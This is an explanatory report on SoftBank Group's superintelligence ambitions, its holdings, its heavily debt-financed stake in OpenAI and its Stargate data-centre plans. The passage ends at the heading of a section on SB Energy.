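# SoftBank Group's artificial superintelligence strategy and its AI governance

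## What is SoftBank, and what does it mean by artificial superintelligence?

SoftBank Group Corp. is a Japanese investment company based in Tokyo. Masayoshi Son founded it in 1981 as a software wholesaler and still runs it as chairman and chief executive. It has since invested in each wave of information technology, from personal computers, the internet, broadband and smartphones to artificial intelligence. Its investments have included an early one in the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which paid off enormously, and one in WeWork, a provider of shared offices, which went very badly. Today it owns about 13% of OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, and is planning some of the world's largest data centres. In June 2024 Son told shareholders that all the company's earlier work had been "a warm up for my great dream to realise artificial super intelligence", as reported in The Star's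 *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions*.

### The companies behind the name

The name "SoftBank" causes confusion because newspapers use it for the parent, while SoftBank Group (2026), in the glossary to its annual report, uses it only for its telecoms subsidiary, SoftBank Corp. The parent is a pure holding company that had 274 employees of its own in March 2025, compared with 67,229 across the companies it consolidates (SoftBank Group, *Major Subsidiaries and Associates*, 2025). Son held 29.68% of the parent's shares at that date, and two companies that carry his name held another 2.6%.

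The holdings below are those of March 2026, from SoftBank Group's *主要な子会社および関連会社* (2026), the list of subsidiaries in its Japanese annual report.

| Company or fund | What it does | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank Corp. | Mobile and broadband services in Japan | SoftBank Group, 40.1% of votes |
| A Holdings | Holds the shares of LY Corporation | SoftBank Corp., 50.0% of votes |
| LY Corporation | Yahoo! JAPAN and the LINE messaging service | A Holdings, 62.4% of votes |
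| Arm | Designs processors and licenses the designs | SoftBank Group, 86.7% of votes |
| Ampere and Graphcore | Design chips for AI computing | SoftBank Group, 100% |
| Vision Fund 1 | Technology investments | SoftBank Group, 33.6% of capital |
| Vision Fund 2 | Technology investments, including the OpenAI shares | SoftBank Group, 82.75% of equity; a company Son controls, 17.25% |

SoftBank Group counts SoftBank Corp. as a subsidiary even though it has less than half the votes. It also counts LY Corporation, which is further down the chain, although its financial interest there is only about an eighth (40.1% of 50% of 62.4%) if votes track ownership. SoftBank Group wrote in the same report that its main subsidiaries run themselves under their own chief executives, so a policy that one of these companies adopts does not automatically apply to another.

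Son is the only outside investor in Vision Fund 2. His company's right to withdraw money from the fund is restricted, but he still gains or loses on OpenAI both as a shareholder of SoftBank Group and through the fund.

The Vision Funds' record is uneven. *‘I am chatting with ChatGPT every day’* (Gordon, 2023) put their losses at $32 billion for the previous year. *Message from SoftBank Vision Funds CEO* (Clavel, 2026) reports that Vision Fund 2 was below cost until the year to March 2026, when it booked $44.7 billion of gains, bringing its cumulative gain to $21.8 billion. By these figures, the fund is ahead only because of its stake in OpenAI, though Alex Clavel, who runs the funds, takes the result as vindication of an early focus on AI. The fund valued that stake at $79.6 billion in March 2026, and SoftBank Group had paid $34.6 billion for it by then, a paper gain of $45 billion. Vision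 Fund 2's other investments have lost about $23 billion in total. Across all the funds, Clavel reports $191.6 billion invested and a cumulative return of $236.9 billion, about 1.24 times the amount invested, before tax, expenses and outside investors' share.

### AGI, ASI and the frontier

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far beyond human ability. SoftBank Group uses the terms in roughly these senses and treats AGI as a milestone on the way to ASI. In *Toward the ASI Era*, the strategy chapter of its 2025 annual report, SoftBank expected AGI within a few years and ASI within ten.

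A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are frontier labs, but SoftBank Group is not. Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from the most capable models, because people either misuse them or lose control of them.

Son's definition of ASI has a moral part and a numerical part. The moral part comes from his June 2026 letter to shareholders, *CEO Message*, in which Son (2026) wrote that ASI "cannot just be high intelligence" and must support the evolution of humanity and operate in harmony with human reason and morality. It seems fairer to read this as a description of what he hopes for than as a literal definition. Taken literally, it would exclude any system that did great harm, however intelligent, so ASI could never be dangerous. Yet Son said in October 2026 that superintelligence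 could be "super dangerous" in the wrong hands, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*. He proposes no test in the letter for telling a wise system from a merely clever one.

SoftBank claims that ASI will exceed human capabilities by a factor of 10,000, but it is hard to say what is being measured.

IQ is one candidate, because Son has used it himself. In 2017 he forecast that within 30 years a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average person (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*). But IQ is a ranking. Test designers fix the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and a person's score is their position in the human distribution. Someone who scores 140 is not twice as clever as someone who scores 70. A score of 200 is 6.7 standard deviations above the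 average, a level reached by about one person in 76 billion in a normal distribution. The 100,000 implied by Son's forecast is meaningless because there are no people to compare at that level.

Speed and volume, on the other hand, can be multiplied. A system that did in one hour what takes a person 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work, would be 10,000 times as fast. Ten thousand copies of a system as good as one person would do 10,000 times the work. Son's 2024 explanation is closer to volume. PYMNTS's *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son*, citing CNBC, reports him saying that ASI models would reach the figure by interacting with one another. That would transform the economy, but it is a claim about the supply of labour. Ten thousand competent mathematicians can't necessarily prove a theorem that is beyond each of them, and "far surpasses human wisdom" suggests an ability to solve such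 problems.

### How Son's dates have moved

In October 2023, Son expected AGI in less than ten years (Fortune, 2023). By June 2024, he expected AGI in three to five years and ASI in a decade, according to *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade* (Robson, 2024). A year later, he added a business target of becoming the biggest platform provider for ASI within ten years. On June 1, 2026, he gave CNBC an interview in Paris, according to the Miami Herald. He said of superintelligence, "Now, I say it's coming in the next two years" (CNBC, quoted in Quartz, 2026).

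Son said that he had been deliberately cautious in 2024 and that his private estimate had been four years, not ten. By his account, that estimate has not changed, since four years from June 2024 and two years from June 2026 both give June 2028.

But what he expects by then may have changed. According to 陳's fuller Chinese account of the interview, *「超級智慧」即將到來！孫正義：AI正在設計OpenAI下一代模型*, Son said that within about two years AI would surpass people in 70% to 80% of fields, and that it might be ten times as good as an ordinary person in those fields. Income Magazine gives the same figures in Romanian. In 2024 he had used "one to 10 times" smarter to describe AGI, which he expected between 2027 and 2029. The system he describes for 2028 therefore looks much like his earlier AGI, on the same schedule but now called superintelligence, and it falls short of his 10,000-fold ASI by a factor of a thousand.

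Three weeks after the interview, Son gave shareholders a longer timeline. In his June letter, he described ASI as the task of his 70s and did not mention two years. He was 68, so his 70s will end in 2037 or 2038. Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026), an automated digest of the shareholders' meeting, also puts ASI's arrival "in the next decade".

Son bases the early date on conversations with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and with OpenAI engineers, from whom he learned that "a model is designing" a future model. He argued that at some point human engineers will not be clever enough to design the next model, each model will produce its successor, and the results will become "exponentially smarter than all of us". Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

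The labs were more guarded. OpenAI's spokesperson would not discuss unreleased models and pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose early versions helped its developers diagnose its own training runs. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, but said that AI able to design and develop a successor fully on its own did not yet exist, though it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". An AI that writes most of the code cannot necessarily decide what to build. This evidence makes Son's mechanism plausible but does not show when it would happen. Son is also not a neutral forecaster, because his company gains when investors believe the date is near.

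Anthropic also saw frontier risk in this trend, the same process by which Son expects superintelligence to arrive. It warned that people could lose control of such systems, and thought a coordinated slowdown among the labs would probably be good.

### The four corners

According to Japan Today, Son told the shareholders' meeting of June 24, 2026 that he wanted the company to be "the overwhelming global No.1 provider in four areas": AI models, chips, infrastructure and robots. He likens them to the corners of an Othello board, where a piece can never be turned over and a player who holds the corners can win late from behind. In 2025 SoftBank Group's four areas were chips, robots, data centres and energy, and it treated the makers of AI models as partners. In 2026 it made energy part of infrastructure and added models as a separate area.

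Models are also where SoftBank Group has the least control. Its OpenAI stake cost $64.6 billion, according to TNOnline's *SoftBank tem prejuízo trimestral com perdas extraordinárias ligadas a data centers*, but is still a minority stake. SoftBank Group acknowledged in the risk section of its 2026 annual report that it has limited influence over OpenAI's strategy, and that OpenAI may put its public-benefit mission ahead of shareholder value. Son was bolder at the meeting, saying "we will control the 4 corners of ASI", according to the transcript quoted in Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son*.

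SoftBank has real control in chips through Arm, which designs central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run a computer's programs. Arm licenses its designs to other companies and collects a royalty when they sell chips based on them. Son argues that chatbots and image generators depended mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, but that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, will need many more CPUs to coordinate the work. He adds that Arm's designs use little electricity, which data centres run short of. Arm accounts for most of SoftBank Group's value on paper. Quartr's summary values the Arm holding at ¥55 trillion and the group's net asset value, meaning its holdings less its debt, at ¥74 trillion.

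In March 2026 Arm announced a chip of its own, a processor for data centres that run AI agents, under the brand name Arm AGI CPU. SoftBank Group acknowledged that Arm now competes with some of the customers who license its designs, and that they could switch to another architecture, such as the free RISC-V. Ampere, which SoftBank Group agreed to buy for $6.5 billion in 2025, designs Arm-based processors for AI computing.

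Most of SoftBank Group's infrastructure projects have yet to be built. Its subsidiary Energy Global develops solar plants and data centres in the United States, including a site for Stargate, the data-centre programme that SoftBank Group announced with OpenAI in January 2025. In 2026 SoftBank Group also announced plans for 10 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Ohio and 5 gigawatts in France.

SoftBank has many small positions in robotics. InfoCity's *SoftBank приобретает робототехническое подразделение ABB за $5,375 млрд* (2025) lists the company's own SoftBank Robotics Group and its investments in AutoStore, a Norwegian warehouse-automation company, and in the start-ups Skild AI and Agile Robots. Clavel counts more than 20 Vision Fund investments in "physical AI", meaning AI that acts through machines, with an unrealised value above $8 billion. Son told the June meeting that the company's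 robots had already gone into mass production and that he hoped to make an official announcement soon.

SoftBank Group agreed in October 2025 to buy the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss-Swedish engineering company, for $5.375 billion to add industrial scale to these holdings. The unit had about 7,000 employees and $2.3 billion of revenue in 2024. Mint's *Why Beijing blocked SoftBank’s $5.4 billion ABB Robotics deal?* quotes Kirk Boodry, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, who thought the unit was less inventive than SoftBank's start-ups but had valuable manufacturing knowledge that could turn their ideas into businesses.

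On November 5, 2026, ABB disclosed that China had prohibited the deal. China could do so because much of the business is there. The country accounts for about 30% of ABB's robot-related business and hosts its global robotics headquarters, in Shanghai, and an important production base, according to The Straits Times' *China blocks SoftBank’s US$5.4 billion takeover of engineering group ABB’s robotics division* (2026). The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that Chinese officials feared robot data would leave the country and help train AI models, including OpenAI's. If that is right, the tie between robots and models that makes the four-corner plan attractive to Son also helped to block SoftBank's largest robotics purchase, at least for now. SoftBank's own statement was narrower than the headlines, saying that regulators had prohibited the acquisition of ABB's robotics business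 in China, as reported in tv3.lt's *Milijardinis „SoftBank“ robotikos sandoris susidūrė su Kinijos draudimu* (2026). That wording may leave room for buying the rest, and the two companies were still talking.

### Does one platform take most of the profit?

Son wants all four corners because he expects ASI to reward whoever owns the platform. In June 2025 he compared his aim to the positions of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which benefit from a "winner takes all" dynamic, according to Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider*. In operating systems and online marketplaces, a platform with more users attracts more developers and sellers, who attract more users, until rivals can't catch up and the owner can charge everybody who depends on it. Son also expects the group's companies to create demand for one another. OpenAI's models would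 need data centres, data centres would need Arm's chips, and robots would need all three. On this basis he aims to raise net asset value from ¥74 trillion in June 2026 to ¥1 quadrillion in 2042, which requires growth of nearly 18% a year for 16 years. Investors were less convinced, and valued SoftBank Group at ¥37 trillion, half its net assets.

The main reason for doubt is that no company has yet won the market for AI models. Business customers can often move work from one lab's model to another's without rebuilding everything around it, so having more users does not lock rivals out as it did with operating systems. SoftBank Group listed intensifying competition among the risks to its OpenAI investment. In November 2026 TNOnline carried a Dow Jones report that OpenAI had raised less than half of what it first sought in its latest funding round, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which was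 below its target, while Anthropic was pressing ahead with its stock-market listing. One funding round is weak evidence about who will eventually win, but it suggests that investors still see the competition as open.

Even if OpenAI became the dominant platform, SoftBank Group would own about 13% of it, and most of the profit would go to others. Arm, by contrast, collects royalties from competing chip companies and may do well in a market that nobody dominates.

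## How has SoftBank paid for its stake in OpenAI?

SoftBank Group paid for its OpenAI shares partly by selling other investments, but in 2026 it mostly borrowed the money. It began buying in September 2024 and made its latest payment on October 1, 2026. It has since replaced its most urgent debt with loans due in 2028, which will be much easier to repay if OpenAI is worth more by then.

### The purchases

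Most of SoftBank Group's investment in OpenAI falls under two agreements. In March 2025 it committed up to $40 billion, part of which depended on a change in OpenAI's corporate structure. The final total was $41 billion, of which SoftBank Group paid $30 billion and other investors paid $11 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). In February 2026 SoftBank Group agreed to invest another $30 billion in three equal payments (*Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). Vision Fund 2 holds all the shares.

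| Date | Amount | OpenAI's valuation | Running total | Share owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to September 2025, separate purchases | $3.3 billion | $150 billion at the first purchase | – | – |
| April 2025 | $7.5 billion | $300 billion | $10.8 billion (end of September 2025) | – |
| October to December 2025, separate purchases | $1.3 billion | – | $12.1 billion | – |
| December 26, 2025 | $22.5 billion | $300 billion, the March 2025 price | $34.6 billion | about 11% |
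| April 1, 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion before new money | $44.6 billion | – |
| July 1, 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion before new money | $54.6 billion | – |
| October 1, 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion before new money | $64.6 billion | about 13% |

The two agreements add up to $60 billion, which leaves $4.6 billion of separate purchases. IFR's *SoftBank levers up to raise OpenAI stake as new US$100bn round nears* (2026) gives a running total of $10.8 billion at the end of September 2025, which allows these purchases to be roughly dated. Subtracting the April payment leaves $3.3 billion of separate purchases by then. The total rose by $23.8 billion over the next three months, $1.3 billion more than the December payment, which accounts for the rest.

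The $300 billion figure is more likely to be OpenAI's value after the new investment than before it. The Next Web, a technology news site, calls it the value before the investment, but other reports put that value at $260 billion, and adding the $40 billion commitment gives $300 billion.

Another $30 billion raised SoftBank Group's stake only from 11% to 13% because the round diluted its existing shares. SoftBank was one of several buyers of new shares in that round, which took OpenAI's valuation from $730 billion to $852 billion. Its existing 11% fell to about 9.4%, and its $30 billion bought a further 3.5%.

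### Share sales and loans in 2025

SoftBank Group sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.83 billion in October 2025 and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). It also sold $12.73 billion of T-Mobile US shares between June and December, according to The Next Web.

SoftBank Group raised more money through margin loans, which are secured on shares. If the share price falls, the lender can demand more security or early repayment. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Seeks $5 Billion Margin Loan Backed by Arm Stock* (2025) reported in October that SoftBank Group wanted the $5 billion for OpenAI. Analytics Insight's *SoftBank Returns to Profit in Q4 as OpenAI Valuation Boosts Investment Gains* reports that the company later raised the limit on its Arm loan from $13.5 billion to $20 billion and drew the last $11.5 billion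 in December, the month of its largest payment to OpenAI. It also increased a loan against its SoftBank Corp. shares from ¥800 billion to ¥1.2 trillion.

According to IFR, SoftBank raised $10.1 billion from share sales in the quarter, $9.1 billion from additional margin loans, $6.1 billion from new bonds and $6.5 billion from a short-term loan. The total of $31.8 billion exceeds the $23.8 billion that went into OpenAI, so some of it must have paid for other things. *SoftBank Loads Up On Debt to Pay for OpenAI Bet* (Narioka and Brown) reports $27 billion of additional debt over the same three months, including subsidiaries' debt.

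These sales also left SoftBank Group with fewer shares it can sell on any trading day, because Nvidia and T-Mobile are listed and OpenAI is not.

### The bridge loan and its replacements

On March 27, 2026, SoftBank Group signed a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan to be used until it could arrange longer-term financing, with JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks. SoftBank put up no collateral and had until March 25, 2027 to repay, according to its *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

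SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) show that the company borrowed the full $10 billion on the day of each payment. It drew $30 billion in all from the loan, which it could use for general corporate purposes as well as for OpenAI.

SoftBank repaid the bridge loan about six months early. SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) announced the repayment of the last $25.9 billion on September 15, and the company cancelled the unused $10 billion two weeks later. Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026) lists the funds SoftBank raised in the same quarter, which totaled a company record.

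| Money raised, July to September 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Senior term loan | $11.9 billion |
| Foreign-currency bonds | $11.1 billion |
| Loan tied to the value of OpenAI shares | $10.0 billion |
| Advance payments against Intel shares | $7.4 billion |
| Domestic bonds | $6.9 billion |
| Increase in the loan against Arm shares | $5.0 billion |
| Borrowing against Vision Fund 2 assets | $4.2 billion |
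| Total | $56.5 billion |

SoftBank Group's foreign bonds are high-yield, or "junk", bonds, which means that rating agencies rate the company below investment grade and buyers expect more interest. The Paypers' *SoftBank seeks USD 10 bln OpenAI-backed loan* reports that the company paid 8.5% on ten-year dollar bonds in April, its highest rate on bonds of that kind. In September it sounded out investors in New York about a bond sale of $10 billion to $20 billion, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). Infobae, citing Investing.com, describes the company's bond issues as a record. SoftBank Group used money from the foreign bonds for its October payment to OpenAI, so it borrowed the money for all three of its 2026 payments.

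SoftBank Group took on other debt to repay the bridge loan before its March 2027 deadline. The two new loans, of $10 billion and $11.9 billion, each run for two years. SoftBank also extended its $25 billion Arm loan to September 2028. About $47 billion will therefore fall due within a few weeks in August and September 2028, unless SoftBank repays or extends the loans first.

### Why reports give both $10 billion and $11.87 billion

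These are two different loans, although newspapers connect both with OpenAI and SoftBank Group originally sought $10 billion for each.

SoftBank Group signed the $10 billion loan in August 2026. Mint's *SoftBank secures $10 billion margin loan backed by its OpenAI stake* lists Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and Apollo as the lead arrangers. About 20 banks provided the $11.87 billion loan in September. It is the senior term loan in the table, and Observer rounds it to $11.9 billion. Bloomberg's sources said it would support the OpenAI investment. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, describes the September loan as the second of the two.

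The August loan was hard to arrange. SoftBank Group first asked lenders for $10 billion against its OpenAI shares in April, cut the request to $6 billion in May, and returned to $10 billion in July after offering its own guarantee, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake*. Under the original plan, lenders could have claimed only the shares. They objected because unlisted shares are hard to value and to sell in an emergency, according to *SoftBank-Aktie fester*, a German market report. The guarantee lets them also claim against SoftBank Group. In April the parties discussed an interest rate of about 7.88%, according to The Paypers, which would cost about $788 million a year on $10 billion.

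The OpenAI shares do not seem to be the collateral for this loan, although many reports say they are. Singh (2026), in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, explains that the collateral is the borrower's cash account and that SoftBank has not formally pledged the shares, and Observer agrees. The lenders use the value of OpenAI's preferred shares as a reference, and SoftBank must act if that value falls far enough.

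### How a fall in OpenAI's value could cost SoftBank cash

Suppose investors lose confidence in OpenAI. The effect on the August loan would go roughly like this:

1. The value of OpenAI's preferred shares falls. There is no daily market price, so the evidence would probably come from a new funding round at a lower price, or from private sales.
2. If the fall is large enough, the lenders can require the borrower to put more cash into the account or to repay early. Mint describes the trigger only as a sharp drop, and Observer as a significant fall. Neither gives a percentage.
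3. If the borrower can't pay, SoftBank Group must pay instead, because it guaranteed the loan.
4. SoftBank Group finds the money from its cash, from new borrowing or by selling something.

SoftBank Group could probably repay the entire $10 billion loan. Observer reports that the company had a cash position of ¥5 trillion ($32 billion) at the end of September, although this includes investments and undrawn credit.

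Raising cash would be harder if other AI investments fell in value at the same time. The lenders on the $25 billion Arm loan can also demand cash or early repayment if Arm's share price falls. That loan is non-recourse, so if SoftBank Group refused to pay, the lenders could take the pledged shares but could not claim any remaining debt from the company. SoftBank would presumably pay, however, to avoid losing part of its stake in Arm, its most valuable holding. It might then need to raise cash for both loans when few investors wanted to buy its assets or lend to it.

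### How far could SoftBank's holdings fall?

SoftBank Group measures its own financial safety by its loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which is its adjusted net debt divided by the value of its holdings. Its policy is to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times and below 35% even in an emergency, and to hold enough cash to cover at least two years of bond repayments. The ratio was 15.9% at the end of September 2026.

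SoftBank's debt equals 15.9% of the value of its holdings. If debt stayed the same, the holdings could lose about 36% of their value before the ratio reached 25%, because 15.9 is 25% of 63.6. They could lose about 55% before it reached 35%.

A fall in OpenAI's value could not use up this room on its own. *SoftBank Aktie* (2026), a German market report of December 3, gives September values of ¥38.16 trillion for Arm and ¥20.07 trillion for Vision Fund 2. These total ¥58.23 trillion, and SoftBank Group has other holdings, so Vision Fund 2 made up at most about 34% of the value of all its holdings. If the whole fund, including OpenAI, became worthless, the ratio would still be just below 25%.

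It would also take a fall in Arm, whose value can change quickly. SoftBank Group's holding was worth ¥55 trillion in June and about 30% less by the end of September. The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) changes with the value of that holding. IFR reported an LTV of 20.6% at the end of 2025, and Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary* gives 13.0% for the following June quarter. The ratio fell even though SoftBank Group borrowed heavily that quarter, because its holdings had risen in value.

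The example understates SoftBank's risk in several ways. It assumes that debt stayed the same, but SoftBank paid OpenAI another $10 billion on October 1. If it was still counting that money as cash on September 30, the payment raised the ratio to as much as 18% and reduced the fall it could absorb to about 28%.

SoftBank Group also leaves asset-backed borrowing, such as loans against shares, out of both the holdings and the debt, as it explains in its 2026 annual report. This is reasonable for non-recourse loans, but it makes the value of the remaining holdings more sensitive to share prices. For example, if SoftBank has shares worth 100 with a loan of 10 against them, it counts them as 90. If the share price then falls by 36%, the shares are worth 64 and SoftBank counts 54, a fall of 40%.

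LTV also doesn't measure whether SoftBank can raise cash. A stake in an unlisted company lowers the ratio as much as listed shares of the same value, even though SoftBank can't sell it in a week to meet a payment. Reaching 25% has no automatic consequence, because the limit is a policy that SoftBank Group set for itself. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, told reporters in February 2026 that the limit was not a strict covenant (a promise that lenders can enforce). The margin loans, however, have contractual triggers that lenders could use when LTV is well under 25%.

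### The loss of July to September 2026

SoftBank Group lost ¥1.115 trillion, about $7 billion, in the quarter to September 2026. Lee's *SoftBank posts $7 bn loss as US data centre costs mount* reports that analysts had, on average, expected a profit of ¥129 billion. The largest charge, ¥597.2 billion, was for changes to SoftBank's purchases of power equipment for data centres.

Borrowing was another large cost. Finance costs more than doubled from a year earlier to ¥461.9 billion for the quarter, according to Infobae. SoftBank Group also lost ¥321.9 billion on its Intel contracts, under which it receives cash upfront and settles later. It owes more when Intel's shares rise, as they did.

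None of the loss came from OpenAI. SoftBank Group valued the stake at $99.6 billion at the end of September, against a cost of $54.6 billion. In March the fund's shares were worth $79.6 billion, and SoftBank Group then paid $20 billion for more. Infobae says that the value had not changed since March, which is true of OpenAI's valuation but not of the size of the stake. *SoftBank Quartalszahlen*, a German account of the results, reports that SoftBank Group did not mark the investment up or down over the half-year. The paper gain therefore stayed at $45 billion.

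SoftBank Group's profit in April to September 2025 depended on OpenAI. The group made a profit of ¥2.92 trillion in those months, and Jiji Press puts its investment return from OpenAI at ¥2.16 trillion. In the same half of the following year, without that gain, the group lost ¥768 billion.

The paper gain comes mostly from two increases in OpenAI's valuation. SoftBank Group made its December 2025 payment at the March 2025 price, but IFR reports that it valued its 11% stake at $54.4 billion at the end of the year, which implies about $495 billion for all of OpenAI. The February 2026 round then raised OpenAI's valuation to $730 billion and the stake's to $79.6 billion. SoftBank Group invested in that round, so it helped set the price at which it values its own shares. The Next Web reports that Amazon put $50 billion into the same round and Nvidia $30 billion.

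OpenAI's later round valued the company higher, at $1.25 trillion. Lee reports that it raised about $11 billion, after OpenAI first sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. At $1.25 trillion, 13% of OpenAI would be worth about $160 billion, some $50 billion more than the September book value plus the October payment. SoftBank Group could report a very large gain if it adopted that valuation. But OpenAI raised much less than it first sought, which is a reason to doubt that SoftBank could sell a large part of its stake at a price near that valuation.

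### Is the structure fragile?

Singh argues that SoftBank has built a financial loop around OpenAI. Its OpenAI shares produce most of its paper gains, which raise its net assets and make borrowing easier. SoftBank uses borrowed money to buy more OpenAI shares and to develop data centres, whose main customer is OpenAI. If OpenAI did badly, SoftBank's investment could lose value and its data centres could lose their main customer, just as lenders became more cautious.

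Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026) adds that many of the banks behind the August loan had already lent SoftBank Group money to buy the stake. The lists of lead banks support this, with JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui appearing in both. If OpenAI's value fell sharply, the banks that SoftBank would ask for new money would already be worrying about their old loans.

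In May, The Next Web (2026) reported private offers of OpenAI shares below the $852 billion valuation, with about five sellers for every buyer in some venues. This was an early sign that the price was too high for some investors. But private sales are small and often involve people who want cash quickly, so I would not read too much into them, and a later round valued OpenAI higher, at $1.25 trillion. S&P Global Ratings raised a more lasting concern in March, when it changed its outlook for SoftBank's credit rating from stable to negative because the concentration in OpenAI could harm SoftBank's access to cash and the quality of its assets.

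The Information columnist Peers notes that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon pay for much of their AI spending with cash from their own businesses, whereas SoftBank has relied on loans and asset sales. Michael Kleinberg, a consultant, told Observer that SoftBank had shown it could raise the money but not that the investments would produce enough cash to fund their own expansion.

Goto replied in November that LTV was well below 25%, within the company's policy limits. He said the OpenAI investment was "progressing well" and that he expected AI to bring a large benefit in the medium to long term. Mynavi News' *AI開発に逆風吹き始める中、ソフトバンクGが7680億円の赤字* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company should take investors' worries seriously without reacting emotionally to every short-term rise and fall. In February, he had told reporters that being able to finance an investment "doesn't mean you should invest in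 anything".

SoftBank's record in 2026 supports part of Goto's answer. In August, *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings* (Asharq Al-Awsat) reported that investors were asking how the company would meet $30 billion of obligations due in the second half of the year. By October it had made its last OpenAI payment and repaid the bridge loan. A company in immediate difficulty could not have borrowed so much from so many lenders. Goto's answer is weaker on what happens if confidence in AI falls generally, because SoftBank's LTV would worsen and lenders would withdraw at the same time.

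Investors have become more worried since the results. SoftBank Group's market value fell from about ¥49 trillion in June to about ¥20 trillion on November 13, according to Mynavi News. On November 26 the price of insuring its bonds against default for five years reached 534.6 basis points, the highest in four years, up from about 360 in April. At that price, insuring $10 million of bonds costs about $535,000 a year. Reuters' *Investors see rising risk of SoftBank default as pressure grows on AI* gives an implied default probability of 34.8%. This appears to be the probability over five years, since the usual assumption that bondholders lose 60% in a default gives about 36% over that period. It is likely to be too high as a forecast, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

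On December 4, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was almost 20% short of its revenue target for the last quarter of the year. Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, little changed from two months earlier. SoftBank's shares had risen by as much as 15% that morning and were down by as much as 10.3% after the report, according to *SoftBank Aktie*, a German account published that day. OpenAI had not commented. The weak quarter may reflect a poor product launch more than OpenAI's prospects, but news of it could still lower the price of OpenAI's next funding round.

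### Which debts need OpenAI to grow and list?

The August loan depends most directly on OpenAI. As OpenAI's shares rise in value, the lenders become less likely to demand cash. A listing would also help, because SoftBank Group could then replace the loan with an ordinary margin loan like the one it has against its Arm shares. It would pledge its OpenAI shares, which it has not done for the August loan. The new lenders could see a price every day and sell the shares if they had to, so they might not ask for SoftBank Group's own guarantee. The $4.2 billion borrowed against Vision Fund 2 assets should also become easier to refinance, since OpenAI is by far the fund's largest investment.

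Repayment of the $11.87 billion loan and the bonds depends on SoftBank Group's general ability to pay. A more valuable OpenAI stake lowers SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio, and an OpenAI listing would let SoftBank sell some of its OpenAI shares to repay debt. The Arm loan depends on Arm's share price, which OpenAI's growth helps only indirectly, through demand for processors. The loan against SoftBank Corp. shares has little to do with OpenAI.

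SoftBank also gains if OpenAI moves quickly. OpenAI used up $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $5.7 billion, according to figures from The Information in *SoftBank-Aktie fester*, so it is unlikely to pay dividends that would cover SoftBank's interest. In September Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 while OpenAI dealt with safety concerns, and Infobae, citing Reuters, reports that the listing has moved to 2027. SoftBank would then have between about eight and twenty months to use the listed shares before its loans fall due in August and September 2028. If OpenAI delayed again to make its models safer, SoftBank would have less time and would go on paying interest. SoftBank also has a financial reason to care about safety, because it would lose heavily if a serious accident destroyed OpenAI's value, but it has to pay interest every quarter whether or not an accident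 ever happens.

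## What do Stargate and SoftBank's data centres supply to OpenAI?

SoftBank Group's data centres do not yet supply computing power to OpenAI. SoftBank is building one site for OpenAI in Texas and plans another, more than ten times as large, in Ohio. OpenAI has leased the Ohio site for 20 years, but construction had not begun by late November 2026. Developers measure these sites in gigawatts, because the electricity a site can use limits how many chips it can run. One gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear power plant.

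### What became of Stargate

The partners announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025. The new company was to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its first shareholders were to be SoftBank Group, OpenAI, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. SoftBank Group took financial responsibility and OpenAI took operational responsibility, with Son as chairman.

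By September 2025 the partners were using the name Stargate differently. When they announced five new sites that month, they called it "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform", according to SoftBank Group's *Press Releases* (2026). Here the name refers to OpenAI's data-centre programme, and different companies own the sites.

SoftBank has since made its main deals without a joint company. OpenAI (2026) announced that in January 2026 it and SoftBank Group each agreed to invest $500 million directly in SB Energy, SoftBank's American power and data-centre subsidiary, which leases buildings to OpenAI. These deals do not show whether the partners ever funded the joint company they announced at the White House, but SB Energy did not need it. They also make the $500 billion figure hard to check, because no single company has a budget to compare with it.

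### Who is SB Energy?

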